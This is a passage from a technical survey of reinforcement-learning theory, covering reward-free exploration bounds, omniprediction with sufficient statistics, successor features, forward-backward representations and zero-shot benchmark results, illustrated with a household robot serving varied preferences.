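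This requires far less than a full transition model. Environments that call for the same actions can share a memory, however different their dynamics are. To show that the dynamics can be decoded, Yamin and colleagues also assume that the memory is good enough to predict how well each action would do on a set of "probe" goals, whose values depend on the next state. If two histories then leave the same memory, the next states must have similar probabilities after both, at least in the respects the probes measure. The result comes mostly from this assumption, because predicting the value of a probe is already close to predicting the next state. An agent could act well on ordinary goals without being able to predict probe values.

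Yamin and colleagues tested both results in a small grid where a corridor leads to a fork. The agent must reach either the upper or the lower end, and in half the cases the "up" and "down" controls are swapped without warning. Averaged over eight training runs, a network without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, although always turning the same way would have succeeded 50% of the time. A network that saw its last few steps succeeded 88% of the time, and two recurrent networks, which carry information forward from step to step, succeeded 75% and 78% of the time. When told whether the controls were swapped, the network without memory succeeded every time.

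The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell from a network's internal activity whether the controls were swapped. When the networks first reached the fork, the classifier did no better than chance, because nothing in the corridor indicates whether the controls are swapped. Once a network with memory had tried one arm and returned, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time. Predicting the next position at the fork was harder. A decoder reduced the error from 46% to 17% for the recurrent network that had succeeded 75% of the time, and from 48% to 28% for the other recurrent network. Some error was unavoidable because a network on its first visit could not yet have the answer in memory.

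### The price in data

An agent must gather experience to learn the dynamics, and how much it needs depends on which rewards it may have to serve. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) study an agent that explores without any reward, then receives a reward function and must plan for it without exploring further. These two phases are much like the household assistant's morning and evening.

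The table gives the number of episodes the agent must explore to get within ε of the best possible total reward. S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. The table leaves out constants, less important terms and most logarithms.

| Rewards to serve | Episodes that suffice | Episodes any method needs |
|---|---|---|
| One, known in advance | H²SA/ε² | H²SA/ε² |
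| N fixed rewards, revealed later | log(N) · H⁵SA/ε² | log(N) · H²SA/ε² |
| Every possible reward | H⁵S²A/ε² | H²S²A/ε² |

The middle row comes from *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020). Its lower bound applies to an agent that never sees the reward functions and learns only the reward it received on each step it recorded.

Later work reduced the dependence on H but kept the S² factor for serving every reward. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan et al., 2023) presents a method that needs about H³SA/ε² episodes when the number of fixed rewards is at most polynomial in S, A and H, and about H³S²A/ε² to serve every reward. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and Ji, 2020) shows that if the dynamics stay the same throughout an episode and the total reward is at most 1,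 serving every reward takes about S²A/ε² episodes, which hardly depends on H.

The proof of the lower bound for every reward shows where the second S comes from. Jin and colleagues start with a single state from which each action can lead to many others with nearly equal probability. A reward can assign any scores to these next states, so the agent has to learn the whole list of probabilities to plan well for all such rewards. They then place many copies of this state at the end of a branching path and consider rewards that send the agent to one particular copy. To plan well for all of these rewards, the agent must learn roughly S lists, each with roughly S entries, where S is the number of states.

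An agent needs less data to serve fixed rewards because it can do so with poor estimates of the individual probabilities. Suppose an action leads to any of 1,000 states with equal probability, and the agent has tried it 400 times. About two-thirds of the states have never come up, so the agent estimates their probability as zero. But if a person scored every state between 0 and 1 beforehand, the average score over the 400 tries will usually be within 0.05 of the true average. The estimate is far off only if the person chooses the scores after seeing the data, for example by giving 1 to every state that has come up and 0 to the others. The average over the tries would then be 1, while the true average would be about 0.33.

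People do not choose their preferences to exploit the gaps in a robot's data, so the amount of experience needed for fixed rewards is probably the more relevant figure. It rises very slowly with the number of rewards, N. The natural logarithm of N is about 23 for one reward per person alive, and about 37 for a million rewards per person. In an environment with a million states, serving every possible reward instead of one known reward multiplies the number of episodes by about a million. These figures suggest that serving even a huge number of actual human preferences could take much less experience than serving every conceivable one, though the agent may still have to store everything it recorded.

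Known structure in the environment can further reduce the number of episodes needed. In *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) show that if d known features linearly determine both the transition probabilities and the rewards, about d³H⁶/ε² episodes are enough, regardless of the number of states. If the features are only good enough to express the value of acting optimally, the number of episodes can grow exponentially. Wang and colleagues conclude that the features may have to encode the dynamics as well.

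### How far the theorem reaches

Some of the theorem's assumptions don't hold in real homes. The extraction procedure needs to return to its starting state after each try. A robot can do that after turning a key but not after breaking a vase, so the procedure can't measure the chance of irreversible events, which people often care about a great deal.

Rare events cause a similar problem. If using a stove starts a fire 1% of the time, the most likely number of fires in 50 uses is zero, and the best possible robot always bets on "at most k". Over 50 uses, it would make the same choices for any fire probability below about 1.4%, including zero. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a limited goal depth or a positive failure rate may not learn rare transitions. The exploration method of Jin and colleagues also ignores states that the agent is very unlikely to reach, which is safe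 there because the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. But if a fire would be a loss of 1,000, ignoring a 1% chance of one leaves out an expected loss of 10 per use.

The guarantee also weakens when each action has many possible outcomes. Suppose again that an action leads to any of 1,000 states with equal probability. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound allows an error of almost 0.005 in each probability of 0.001, so a table that gives all 1,000 states a probability of zero would satisfy it. An agent can therefore "contain a world model" in the theorem's sense and still know almost nothing about what this action does.

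Richens and colleagues say the theorem proves only that the agent's policy encodes a model of the world, not that the agent uses one to plan. The agent need not have a separate part that simulates the world. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would also encode a model. But any representation that lets the agent choose well for all these goals must preserve the transition probabilities to within the stated error, in whatever form it stores them.

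More importantly, the goals in the proof are designed to measure probabilities. Some people have such goals. A factory manager, for example, may want no more than two faulty parts in every fifty. Richens and colleagues also think other sets of simple tasks would probably force an agent to learn the dynamics. But the procedure works only if the agent performs well across a range of thresholds for every transition the observer wants to recover. Ordinary requests seldom cover all of these cases. A homeowner with a stiff lock wants the robot to know whether oiling it or calling a locksmith is more likely to work, and the robot can compare them correctly with only a rough idea of each probability.

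## The case for a few statistics when losses share a shape

The arguments for keeping everything rely on families so varied that any information the agent drops would matter to some preference. Many real families are less varied. A forecaster may not know what a shopkeeper will pay for stock, but does know that unsold goods cost money and that running out loses sales. When losses share a shape like this, a short list of numbers can be enough for all of them, even if there are infinitely many.

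### Predicting first and learning the loss later

Computer scientists study this problem as omniprediction, which Gopalan, Kalai, Sharan, Reingold and Wieder introduced in 2021. An omnipredictor has two parts. The first turns an observation, x, into a prediction, p(x), without access to the loss. The second takes that prediction and a loss and returns an action, without using x or the training data again. For the household assistant, the first part runs in the morning and the second in the evening.

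The guarantee compares the omnipredictor with a benchmark class, a set of rules for choosing an action from x, such as all small decision trees. For every loss in the family, acting on p(x) must have an expected loss at most ε above that of the best rule in the class for that loss. The predictor must be the same for every loss, even though the best rule may differ.

If the outcome is yes or no, the probability of yes is the whole posterior, so one number is enough for any loss. For a continuous outcome such as rainfall or demand, the posterior is an entire curve. *Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions* (Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2024) examines which facts about that curve a family of losses depends on.

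### Why a shared basis is enough

Let the outcome, y, be a number between 0 and 1. Once we fix an action, a, the loss is a function of y alone. Suppose there are d fixed functions, s₁ to s_d, whose combinations come within ε of every such function, for every loss in the family and every action:

ℓ(a, y) ≈ r₀(a) + r₁(a)·s₁(y) + … + r_d(a)·s_d(y).

Taking the expected value of both sides replaces each s(y) with its average. The d averages therefore determine the expected loss of every action to within ε. An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated loss does at most 2ε worse than the best action, because it can overestimate the best action's loss by ε and underestimate the chosen action's loss by ε. Gopalan and colleagues call these averages sufficient statistics for the family, and the smallest d that achieves this accuracy is the family's approximate dimension.

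The weights, r, can depend on the person and the action in any way, since the agent can work them out in the evening. The losses only need to share a shape in y. For example, a person who refuses to carry anything yellow, whatever the weather, adds no statistics to the list.

### How many statistics a family needs

Suppose people dislike errors according to some even power of their size. The fourth power expands to

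(a − y)⁴ = a⁴ − 4a³y + 6a²y² − 4ay³ + y⁴,

so its expected value depends only on the averages of y, y², y³ and y⁴, which are called the first four moments. In the same way, the first p moments are exactly enough for every even power up to p.

With a small tolerance ε, about √(p · log(1/ε)) moments can replace the first p. With Gopalan and colleagues' construction, the first 26 moments can replace the first 100 at ε = 0.01. Some of the weights on those 26 moments run into the millions, so the agent would have to know the moments to many decimal places, and storing them would still take many bits. Using a different polynomial basis reduces the total size of the weights to about d.

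A broader family contains every Lipschitz loss, meaning every loss that changes no faster than y does. The agent can divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of width ε and keep the probability that y falls in each, which takes about 1/ε statistics. It can't manage with far fewer. Suppose ε = 0.001, and consider 251 points spaced 0.004 apart across the range. For any pattern of pluses and minuses on these points, some Lipschitz loss equals +0.002 at every plus and −0.002 at every minus. An approximation within 0.001 must get every sign right, and combinations of fewer than 251 functions cannot produce every pattern of signs on 251 points. The constant r₀ counts as one of those functions, so the agent needs at least 250 statistics.

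Losses that wiggle like this are strange. If we also require each loss to be convex in y, meaning that its graph bends only upwards, the number of statistics needed falls to about ε^(−2/3).

| Losses, for each fixed action | Statistics | At ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | 2 |
| Even powers up to p | p | at most p |
| Convex and Lipschitz | about ε^(−2/3) | about 100 |
| All Lipschitz | about 1/ε | about 1,000 |

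The last two rows leave out constants and logarithms, which matter at this scale. One version of the convex bound includes a factor of (ln 1/ε)^(4/3), which is about 13 at ε = 0.001. If the constants were equal, that factor would cancel the tenfold saving. At ε = 0.000001 the saving would be about threefold, and it would keep growing as ε shrinks.

### Where the saving comes from

The construction for convex losses goes as follows, with ε = 0.001:

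1. Round the outcome to one of 1,000 grid points. This changes any loss by at most 0.001.
2. Write the loss as a straight line plus a sum of hinges. A hinge is a function that stays at zero up to some point and then rises at a slope of 1. Because a convex loss bends only upwards and its slope stays between −1 and 1, the weights on the hinges are positive and add up to at most 2. Small errors in the hinges therefore can't pile up.
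3. Keep only every tenth hinge, or 100 in all. To rebuild a missing hinge, start from the last one kept before it and subtract up to ten steps, which are functions that jump from 0 to 1 at some grid point and stay there.
4. Approximate the steps. In units of 0.001, each step has a height of 1, so if each is off by a tenth, ten of them are off by at most one unit.

The compression happens in the last stage. Each grid point gets its own random string of k entries, each +1 or −1. When two different strings are multiplied entry by entry, the products average close to zero, typically within 1/√k, while a string multiplied by itself averages exactly 1. For each of the k positions, the agent stores the expected value of the entry there when y is drawn from the posterior. From these k numbers it can estimate the probability of any grid point to within about 1/√k. Doing the same for blocks of 2, 4,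 8 and more neighbouring points lets it estimate the steps too, since any step is made up of a few blocks. An error of a tenth requires a k of about 100, ignoring logarithmic factors, which matches the 100 hinges.

The lower bound reverses the construction. If we take three hinges ten grid points apart, add the outer two and subtract the middle one twice, the result on a coarse grid with the same spacing is a spike at one point and zero everywhere else. Any list of statistics good enough for the hinges must therefore also distinguish about 100 spikes. The mathematician Noga Alon had shown how many functions are needed to approximate a given number of spikes, and his bound gives ε^(−2/3) again.

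A hinge is half the sum of a straight line and the absolute error |a − y|, so the absolute-error loss alone has this large approximate dimension. Squared error, by contrast, needs only the averages of y and y².

### A retailer with a changing wholesale price

Gopalan and colleagues motivate the theory with a retailer who must decide how much of an item to stock. The stock a and the demand y both lie between 0 and 1. Each unit costs the retailer c wholesale and sells for $1, so the loss is c·a − min(a, y). The value of c changes daily, and the forecaster has to build the model before knowing it.

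A little extra stock costs c per unit and sells only if demand is above a. It is worth buying as long as the chance of that exceeds c, so the best stock satisfies

P(demand above a) = c.

If demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a retailer who pays $0.30 should stock 0.7.

The forecaster needs the whole distribution to serve every possible cost exactly. The argument is the same as the betting one, with stock as the ticket and c as its price.

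Now suppose the forecaster keeps only the expected sales at stock levels of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A retailer with any c can use these ten statistics to calculate the expected loss at each level, then pick the best level or stock nothing. Moving down from the ideal stock to the nearest level on the list adds at most 1 − c per unit to the expected loss, and moving up adds at most c per unit. The better of the two moves adds at most 0.1 · c(1 − c), which is no more than 2.5 cents for any c when full sales would bring in a dollar. With evenly spread demand and a cost of $0.35, the added loss is about an eighth of a cent. Using a hundred evenly spaced levels instead of ten would cut the worst case to a quarter of a cent.

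### Property elicitation

Statisticians say that a loss elicits a property of a distribution if reporting the property's true value is the only way to minimise the expected loss. Squared loss elicits the mean. According to Sevetlidis, absolute loss elicits the median and quantile losses elicit quantiles. The retailer's loss is a quantile loss plus a term that the stock doesn't affect, so each wholesale cost elicits a different quantile of demand.

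No loss can elicit certain properties, such as the variance. If the same report is best for two distributions, it is also best for any mixture of them, because the expected loss under the mixture is a weighted average of the expected losses under the two. But an outcome that is always 0 and an outcome that is always 1 both have a variance of zero, while a fair coin toss between them has a variance of 0.25. An agent can still compute the variance from the averages of y and y², which losses do elicit. Frongillo and Kash define a property's elicitation complexity as the number of elicitable reports needed to compute it, which is two for the variance.

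This count differs from approximate dimension. A person with absolute loss can choose the best action from a single number, the median. But the median is not the expected value of any fixed function, and estimating that person's loss for every action takes on the order of ε^(−2/3) statistics. The lower bound therefore applies to an agent that estimates the loss of every action, and an agent that only has to choose the best action may need less.

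When an agent has to learn from data, expected values have the advantage of combining easily. The averages of two groups of days, together with the group sizes, give the average over all the days, but the two medians don't give the overall median.

### Learning the statistics from data

So far the agent has known the posterior. In practice it learns from past cases and may never see the same x twice. Gopalan and colleagues prove that a predictor of sufficient statistics is an omnipredictor if it meets two conditions, apart from small errors:

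- Calibration means that the predictions are right on average among all the cases that receive the same prediction. It rains on 40% of the days with a 40% forecast.
- Multiaccuracy means that the prediction errors are uncorrelated with each of a list of tests. The tests are functions of x built from the losses and the benchmark rules.

Calibration is not enough alone, and neither is a test that compares the average forecast with how often it rains on a chosen set of days. If it rains on 40% of days, a forecaster who says 40% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. If it rains on 70% of the days with towering clouds, testing the forecasts on those days exposes the problem. Now suppose the forecaster says 90% on half of those days and 50% on the other half, though the chance is 70% on all of them. The forecasts pass the test because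 they average 70%, but someone who carries an umbrella when the chance is above 60% will leave it at home on half of those days.

The proof compares the real world with a simulated one, in which the outcome depends on x only through the prediction. Acting on the prediction is nearly optimal in the simulation, so it does about as well there as any benchmark rule. The two conditions ensure that the agent's loss and the benchmark's loss both change little when real outcomes replace simulated ones. The total error is at most 3(dα + λβ + δ), where α and β are the errors in multiaccuracy and calibration, λ is the total size of the weights, and δ is the error of the basis.

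A predictor of several moments can report values that no distribution could have together, a problem that doesn't arise with single probabilities. For example, it could report a mean of 0.5 and a mean square of 0.2, even though the mean square can't be less than the square of the mean, which is 0.25. Calibration also helps here, because a calibrated predictor's reports match averages that really occurred and so can't stray far from what is possible.

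The time and data needed for learning grow exponentially with the number of statistics, because the algorithm divides the space of predictions into cells and checks calibration in each one. With ten statistics between −1 and 1 and cells a tenth wide, there are about ten trillion cells. A short list of statistics therefore matters even more for learning than for storage.

Lu, Roth and Shi (2025), in *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*, avoid this problem by requiring predictions to be right only on average over the cases in which a given person would take a given action. For convex Lipschitz losses on a single number, the data required then grows roughly as ε^(−8/3), which is about 200,000 examples at ε = 0.01, ignoring logarithms and the number of actions.

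### What the benchmark hides

An omnipredictor only has to match the best rule in the benchmark class, which may be far from the best possible action. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) shows how little this can require. Suppose the outcome is 1 in half of all cases and 0 in the rest, and the pattern is so complicated that no rule in the class does noticeably better than guessing. A predictor that always outputs 0.5 is then an omnipredictor for all convex Lipschitz losses. A predictor that outputs 1 whenever the outcome will be 1 and 0.5 whenever it will be 0 is also an omnipredictor, because moving predictions towards the truth preserves the guarantee. An omnipredictor can therefore be wrong even on average, since this second predictor's outputs average 0.75 while the outcomes average 0.5.

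Calibration and multiaccuracy are thus sufficient for omniprediction but not necessary. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that a form of both is necessary for a stronger guarantee. Under that guarantee, the predictor's advantage over each benchmark rule must be about the same in the simulated world as in the real one.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all situations, so a predictor can meet it while doing badly in a few of them. *Panprediction* (2025) extends the guarantee to cover many groups of situations as well as many losses at once.

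These weaknesses affect the learning guarantee but not the argument from a shared basis, which uses no benchmark. An agent that knows the true values of the statistics gets within 2ε of the best possible action. But if it has learned them only well enough to match simple rules, it may have the right number of statistics and still estimate them poorly.

Even with yes-or-no outcomes, where the list has one entry, some families of losses are too varied to learn. In *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026) study a forecaster who sees one case at a time, with no assumption about how the outcomes arise. The losses are bounded and proper, meaning that reporting the true probability is optimal, but they can jump at any threshold, as an umbrella carrier's does. For any forecaster, there is a sequence of T cases and a loss in this family for which the forecaster's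 total loss is at least T/12 higher than that of the better of two simple rules. In the proof, they choose the threshold after the outcomes, so that one of the rules is right every time.

An opponent with hindsight picks this threshold, like the scores chosen to exploit gaps in a robot's data. Liu and colleagues also show that the problem goes away under a condition called mixability, which squared loss, log loss and all proper Lipschitz losses satisfy. The forecaster's total excess loss then grows only as T^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the excess per case shrinks towards zero. No forecaster can improve on that rate for the whole family.

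### Outcomes with many dimensions

The most serious objection is that the state of a house, unlike rainfall or demand, is not a single number. Lu and colleagues work with d quantities at once, each between 0 and 1, and show that the number of statistics needed depends greatly on how a person's concerns combine. The table leaves out constants.

| Losses over d quantities | Statistics | d = 20, ε = 0.01 |
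|---|---|---|
| Sum of p-th powers of separate errors | pd | 40 for p = 2 |
| A weighted sum raised to the power β | d^β | 400 for β = 2 |
| Cobb–Douglas | (1/ε)^(ln d) | about a million |
| All Lipschitz | (1/ε)^d | 10⁴⁰ |

Economists use Cobb–Douglas functions, which multiply powers of the quantities, to describe goods that are worth more in combination. The exponents can differ from person to person in this family. In the second row, the weighted sum can also use curved functions of the quantities, but everyone must share those functions and can differ only in the weights.

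The last row reflects more than a weakness of the method, because the argument from patterns of signs works on a grid in any number of dimensions. With twenty quantities and a generous ε of 0.1, the grid has three points along each dimension, or 3²⁰ in total, so the agent needs about 3.5 billion statistics.

Convexity may not keep the number of statistics small either. Leontief losses, which depend only on the quantity that is scarcest relative to a person's needs, are convex. Lu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of statistics these losses require, and it still grows exponentially with d, though it grows much more slowly as ε shrinks than the bound for the general case. They do not show that so many are necessary.

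Outcomes with more than two classes raise a similar difficulty. For yes-or-no outcomes, theorists can build every proper loss from a one-dimensional family of simple ones. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) reports that no finite-dimensional family is enough for three or more classes, and leaves open whether efficient omniprediction is possible in that case. According to *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026), nearly all earlier work dealt with two classes. Methods for more classes have since appeared, including algorithms in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) that run efficiently whenever the agent can efficiently learn from one case at a time.

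*Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact number of statistics needed in one setting. It compares the predictor with rules that take weighted sums of the observed features, with a limit on the size of the weights. The losses belong to a family that includes the usual loss of logistic regression. If there are K classes, K − 1 weighted sums of the features are enough to match the best such rule for every loss in the family. If there are fewer than K − 1 features, the predictor needs no more sums than features. In the worst case, no smaller number is enough. The number doesn't grow as the required accuracy increases.

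With three kinds of weather, two sums are enough, even if the agent observes a thousand features of the sky. But if each combination of the twenty yes-or-no facts about a house is a class, K − 1 is over a million, far more than any plausible number of features. In the worst case, the household assistant has to keep every feature, so it gets no compression where compression would be useful.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, give a partial solution to the problem of long lists. For losses built from m basis functions, where m may be infinite, they study how much data it takes to check that a predictor correctly estimates people's losses given the actions they take. If everyone always takes the action that looks best, the check needs at least on the order of √m examples, because choices switch suddenly when two actions are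 nearly tied. If people choose slightly at random, favouring the actions that look better, the number of examples no longer depends on m. This result reduces the data the agent needs but not the number of statistics, which the method handles without listing them.

When outcomes have many dimensions, whether a short list of statistics is enough therefore depends on how people's concerns combine. If a homeowner's losses from cold, delay and other such quantities simply add up, twenty quantities require about forty statistics under squared error. If the concerns interact, as when someone minds an unlocked door only when nobody is home, the agent must also keep statistics about combinations of quantities. If there is no limit on the size of those combinations, the list amounts to the full posterior.

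## The case for fixed features when rewards share a structure

When everyone's losses have the same form, a few averages are enough to score a single action. Similarly, if each person's reward is a weighted sum of the same features, an agent that acts over time needs to predict only the total of each feature over the future.

### Successor features

Suppose a household robot earns a reward r(s) in each situation s, and that

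r(s) = w₁·φ₁(s) + … + w_d·φ_d(s).

The features, φ, might be the floor area cleaned and the noise made in a step. People share the same features and differ only in their weights, w. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. Its value is the expected total of future rewards, with a reward t steps away counting γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 for a patient person.

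Because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values,

value = w₁·ψ₁ + … + w_d·ψ_d,

where ψᵢ is the expected discounted total of feature i under the policy. These totals are the policy's successor features. If vacuuming gives totals of 10 for cleaning and 8 for noise, and sweeping gives 6 and 1, then someone with weights of 1 and −0.2 values vacuuming at 8.4 and sweeping at 5.8. Someone with a sleeping baby and weights of 1 and −1 values them at 2 and 5. The robot can work this out in the evening without trying either again.

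A robot with several stored policies can also combine them. If it always takes the action with the highest value under any of them, it does at least as well as the best single policy in the store. But every set of weights has its own best policy, and the robot can't store them all. Universal successor features get around this by making the weights an input. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method, which amounts to four steps:

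1. Choose the features.
2. During training, draw random weights, as if someone had asked for them.
3. Train a network to predict the feature totals under the policy that always takes the action with the highest weighted total for those weights.
4. When a real person arrives, find the weights that best fit their reward and follow the corresponding policy.

With a perfectly trained network, this is optimal for every reward that is exactly a weighted sum of the features. For other rewards, Di Ventura and colleagues show that the mismatch reduces the total discounted reward by at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest error in the fitted reward. If γ = 0.95 and the fitted reward is never off by more than 0.01, the loss is at most 0.4. For comparison, a reward of 1 at every step would total 20.

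### Forward-backward representations

Successor features leave open who chooses the features. Forward-backward representations learn them from the way the agent moves around its world.

The starting point is a table of expected future visits. For each state and action, it lists how often the agent will visit each state under a given policy, with later visits discounted. For any rewards, multiplying the visits by the rewards and adding up the results gives the policy's value. But the table is large, with 20,000 entries for 100 states and 2 actions, and every policy has its own table.

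The method replaces each table with two lists of d numbers. The backward list, B(s′), describes a state as a destination. The forward list, F(s, a, z), describes where the agent is heading if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy z. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up should give the expected visits, relative to how common s′ is in the data. The policies and rewards fit together as follows:

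1. To encode a reward, average r(s)·B(s) over the states in the data. This gives d numbers, called z.
2. Policy z takes the action for which the sum of F(s, a, z) times z is highest.
3. During training, draw many random values of z and adjust F and B until they predict the visits under each of these policies.

*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) proves that if the predictions are exact for every z, policy z is optimal for any reward encoded as z. But d numbers are rarely enough for exact predictions. Rewards on 100 states can vary in 100 independent ways, so if d = 5, there are 95 independent ways to change a reward without changing z, and therefore without changing what the agent does. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) points out that exact predictions in a continuous space require infinitely many numbers. With a finite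 d, exact optimality is guaranteed only for rewards that are weighted sums of the d functions in B, as with successor features.

A short list can still be a good approximation, because the distant future depends little on where the agent starts. Touati and colleagues note that this is not true of single steps. A robot barely moves in one step, so a model of its next position must keep nearly every position separate.

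### A ring of 100 cells

A small example shows what information a fixed list of features keeps. A robot moves around a ring of 100 cells, one cell left or right at each step. The list has five features: a constant, a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle around the ring, and a sine and a cosine that complete two.

If someone's reward is a cosine that completes one cycle, the features capture it fully. If the reward is 1 in a single cell and 0 elsewhere, the closest weighted sum of the features is a bump with a height of 0.05, and its squared size is 5% of the original's. No other five features would do better on average, because the shares of squared size kept for the 100 possible goal cells always add up to 5, an average of 5% per cell.

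Touati and colleagues point out that a sine and a cosine that each complete one cycle around the grid are enough for reaching any cell by the shortest route. These two features keep only 2% of the reward, but that part rises steadily towards the goal from both sides. In a ten-dimensional grid, 20 features, a sine and a cosine for each dimension, are enough to reach every cell.

Adding features can even make the agent act worse. With all five, the approximate reward has a second, smaller peak of 0.01 on the far side of the ring. If γ = 0.95 and the robot starts there, staying near that peak yields a discounted return of about 0.20, while crossing to the goal yields about 0.14, so the robot stays. At γ = 0.99, it crosses to the goal. The share of a reward that the features capture therefore does not reliably predict how well the agent will act.

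### Ollivier's optimal features

Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, looks for the features that give the best average performance when nothing is known about the task. He does not assume that the rewards are weighted sums of the features, and he considers three kinds of random task:

- In goal-reaching tasks, the whole reward is in one random place.
- In dense tasks, every place has its own independent random reward.
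- In scattered tasks, a random number of places have rewards of random size and sign.

The best d features turn out to be the same for all three.

The proof starts from a reference policy, usually the behaviour that produced the training data. Ollivier assumes a large penalty for departing from this policy, so the agent makes only small changes, shifting some probability towards actions that are better than the policy's average in the same state. An action's advantage is the difference between its value and that average. Ollivier shows that the agent's net gain is proportional to the squared size of the true advantages minus the squared size of the agent's errors in estimating them.

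Averaged over random tasks, the gain is a sum of one term per feature. Each term is the squared size of the advantages that would result if that feature were the reward. The best features are therefore the equal-sized, uncorrelated reward patterns for which the choice of action matters most. They are the leading eigenfunctions of an operator built from the dynamics and the reference policy, meaning the patterns that the operator rescales by the largest factors without changing their shape.

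These patterns are sines and cosines on the ring when the reference policy moves left or right at random and rewards depend only on the cell reached. A wave that advances by an angle ω per cell has a score of sin²ω / (1 − γ·cos ω)².

| Times round the ring | Score at γ = 0.95 | Score at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 447 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 199 |
| 5 | 10.3 | 38 |
| 25 | 1 | 1 |

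The constant is useless because a uniform reward gives no reason to prefer any action. For a very patient person, the slowest waves matter most because they describe which side of the ring is better. At γ = 0.95, a reward 20 steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one, and the best waves repeat every 20 cells. Ollivier finds the same tendency in general deterministic environments, where the best features describe large-scale variation when γ is near 1 and differences between neighbouring options when γ is near 0.

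The right features therefore depend on how patient the person is, and patience is part of a person's preferences. An agent that serves both patient and impatient people would need both slow and fast waves.

The agreement between the three kinds of task is also weaker evidence than it looks. The gain depends on the square of the reward, so all that matters about a family of random tasks is how rewards in different places vary together. In all three of Ollivier's families, they do not vary together, apart from a constant that does not affect any choice. Real preferences are unlikely to be like this. Someone who wants a clean kitchen counter probably wants a clean kitchen table too, and a family with such patterns could have different best features.

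Ollivier acknowledges that it is unclear how far the result extends beyond small departures from the reference policy, and he gives no algorithm for learning the features. He also shows that one obvious method, minimizing a common reinforcement-learning error, can't find them. This error is the difference between each predicted value and the next reward plus the discounted value that follows. Averaged over random dense or goal-reaching tasks, its square depends only on the number of features. On the ring, with 100 cells and 2 actions, any five independent features leave the same total of 200 − 5 = 195.

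### Zero-shot benchmarks

Zero-shot reinforcement learning means training without rewards and then acting well on a new reward without further learning or planning. Touati and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of methods, testing forward-backward representations and ten kinds of successor features on 13 tasks. The tasks involved a maze and simulated walking, running and four-legged bodies. The researchers trained each method on recorded movements, usually with 50 features, then gave it 10,000 examples of the new reward or, in the maze, just the goal. As a baseline, they also trained a conventional algorithm on the same recordings with the reward included.

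On average, forward-backward representations reached 81% of the conventional algorithm's performance, and the best successor features, Laplacian eigenfunctions, reached 74%. Laplacian eigenfunctions are smooth patterns that change as little as possible from one step to the next. Ollivier's optimal features resemble both, which may explain why the two methods did well.

Features that describe the state accurately did not always work. In the maze, the robot's two coordinates give its exact position, but a weighted sum of them can only reward going as far as possible in one direction, not stopping at a chosen point. A representation can thus contain all the relevant information and still fail because the method can only use it through weighted sums.

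*Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, 2025) compares several later methods, including BREEZE, which it introduces. BREEZE is a forward-backward method that uses more expressive networks and favours actions found in the data. HILP, also compared, learns a map in which distances match travel times. The scores below are total rewards, so they can be compared only within a row. They come from recordings made by one exploration method.

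| Body and data | Laplacian features | Forward-backward | HILP | BREEZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, full data | 516 | 661 | 665 | 693 |
| Quadruped, full data | 330 | 671 | 674 | 725 |
| Robot arm, full data | 18 | 32 | 52 | 84 |
| Walker, 100,000 steps | – | 264 | – | 525 |
| Quadruped, 100,000 steps | – | 176 | – | 474 |
| Robot arm, 100,000 steps | – | 7 | – | 36 |

The full-data scores somewhat overstate every method's performance, because Zheng and colleagues report the best result at any point in training. An agent without access to the test rewards could not tell when to stop. Zheng and colleagues also found that standard forward-backward networks often predict negative visit counts, which are impossible, and that many predictions are far too large.

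*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) questions when exact forward-backward representations exist and shows that the usual training can struggle to converge. Its simpler alternative predicts visits only under the behaviour that produced the data, then makes one round of improvements for each new reward. This raised zero-shot performance by an average of 24% across ten sets of tasks. Di Ventura and colleagues note that the method has no guarantee of optimality, but one round of improvement is close to the setting of Ollivier's theorem. Ollivier's assumption may therefore be less limiting in practice than it seems, at least on these benchmarks.

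Another improvement came from changing which tasks the agent practises. Most methods draw weights at random, with every direction equally likely. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) proves that the average variance in reward between policies is then the variance of the feature totals, summed over all features and divided by the number of features. If an agent's behaviours differ along only 5 directions, with a variance of 1 in each, the average is 0.1 with 50 features and 0.01 with 500, so most practice tasks hardly distinguish good behaviour from bad.

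Bendib and colleagues instead take short stretches of recorded behaviour and use the features seen there as the weights. This improved zero-shot performance by 20% on average. The gain comes from concentrating on rewards that recorded behaviour can affect, instead of serving all rewards equally. This works because the test tasks, such as walking and jumping, have rewards of that kind.

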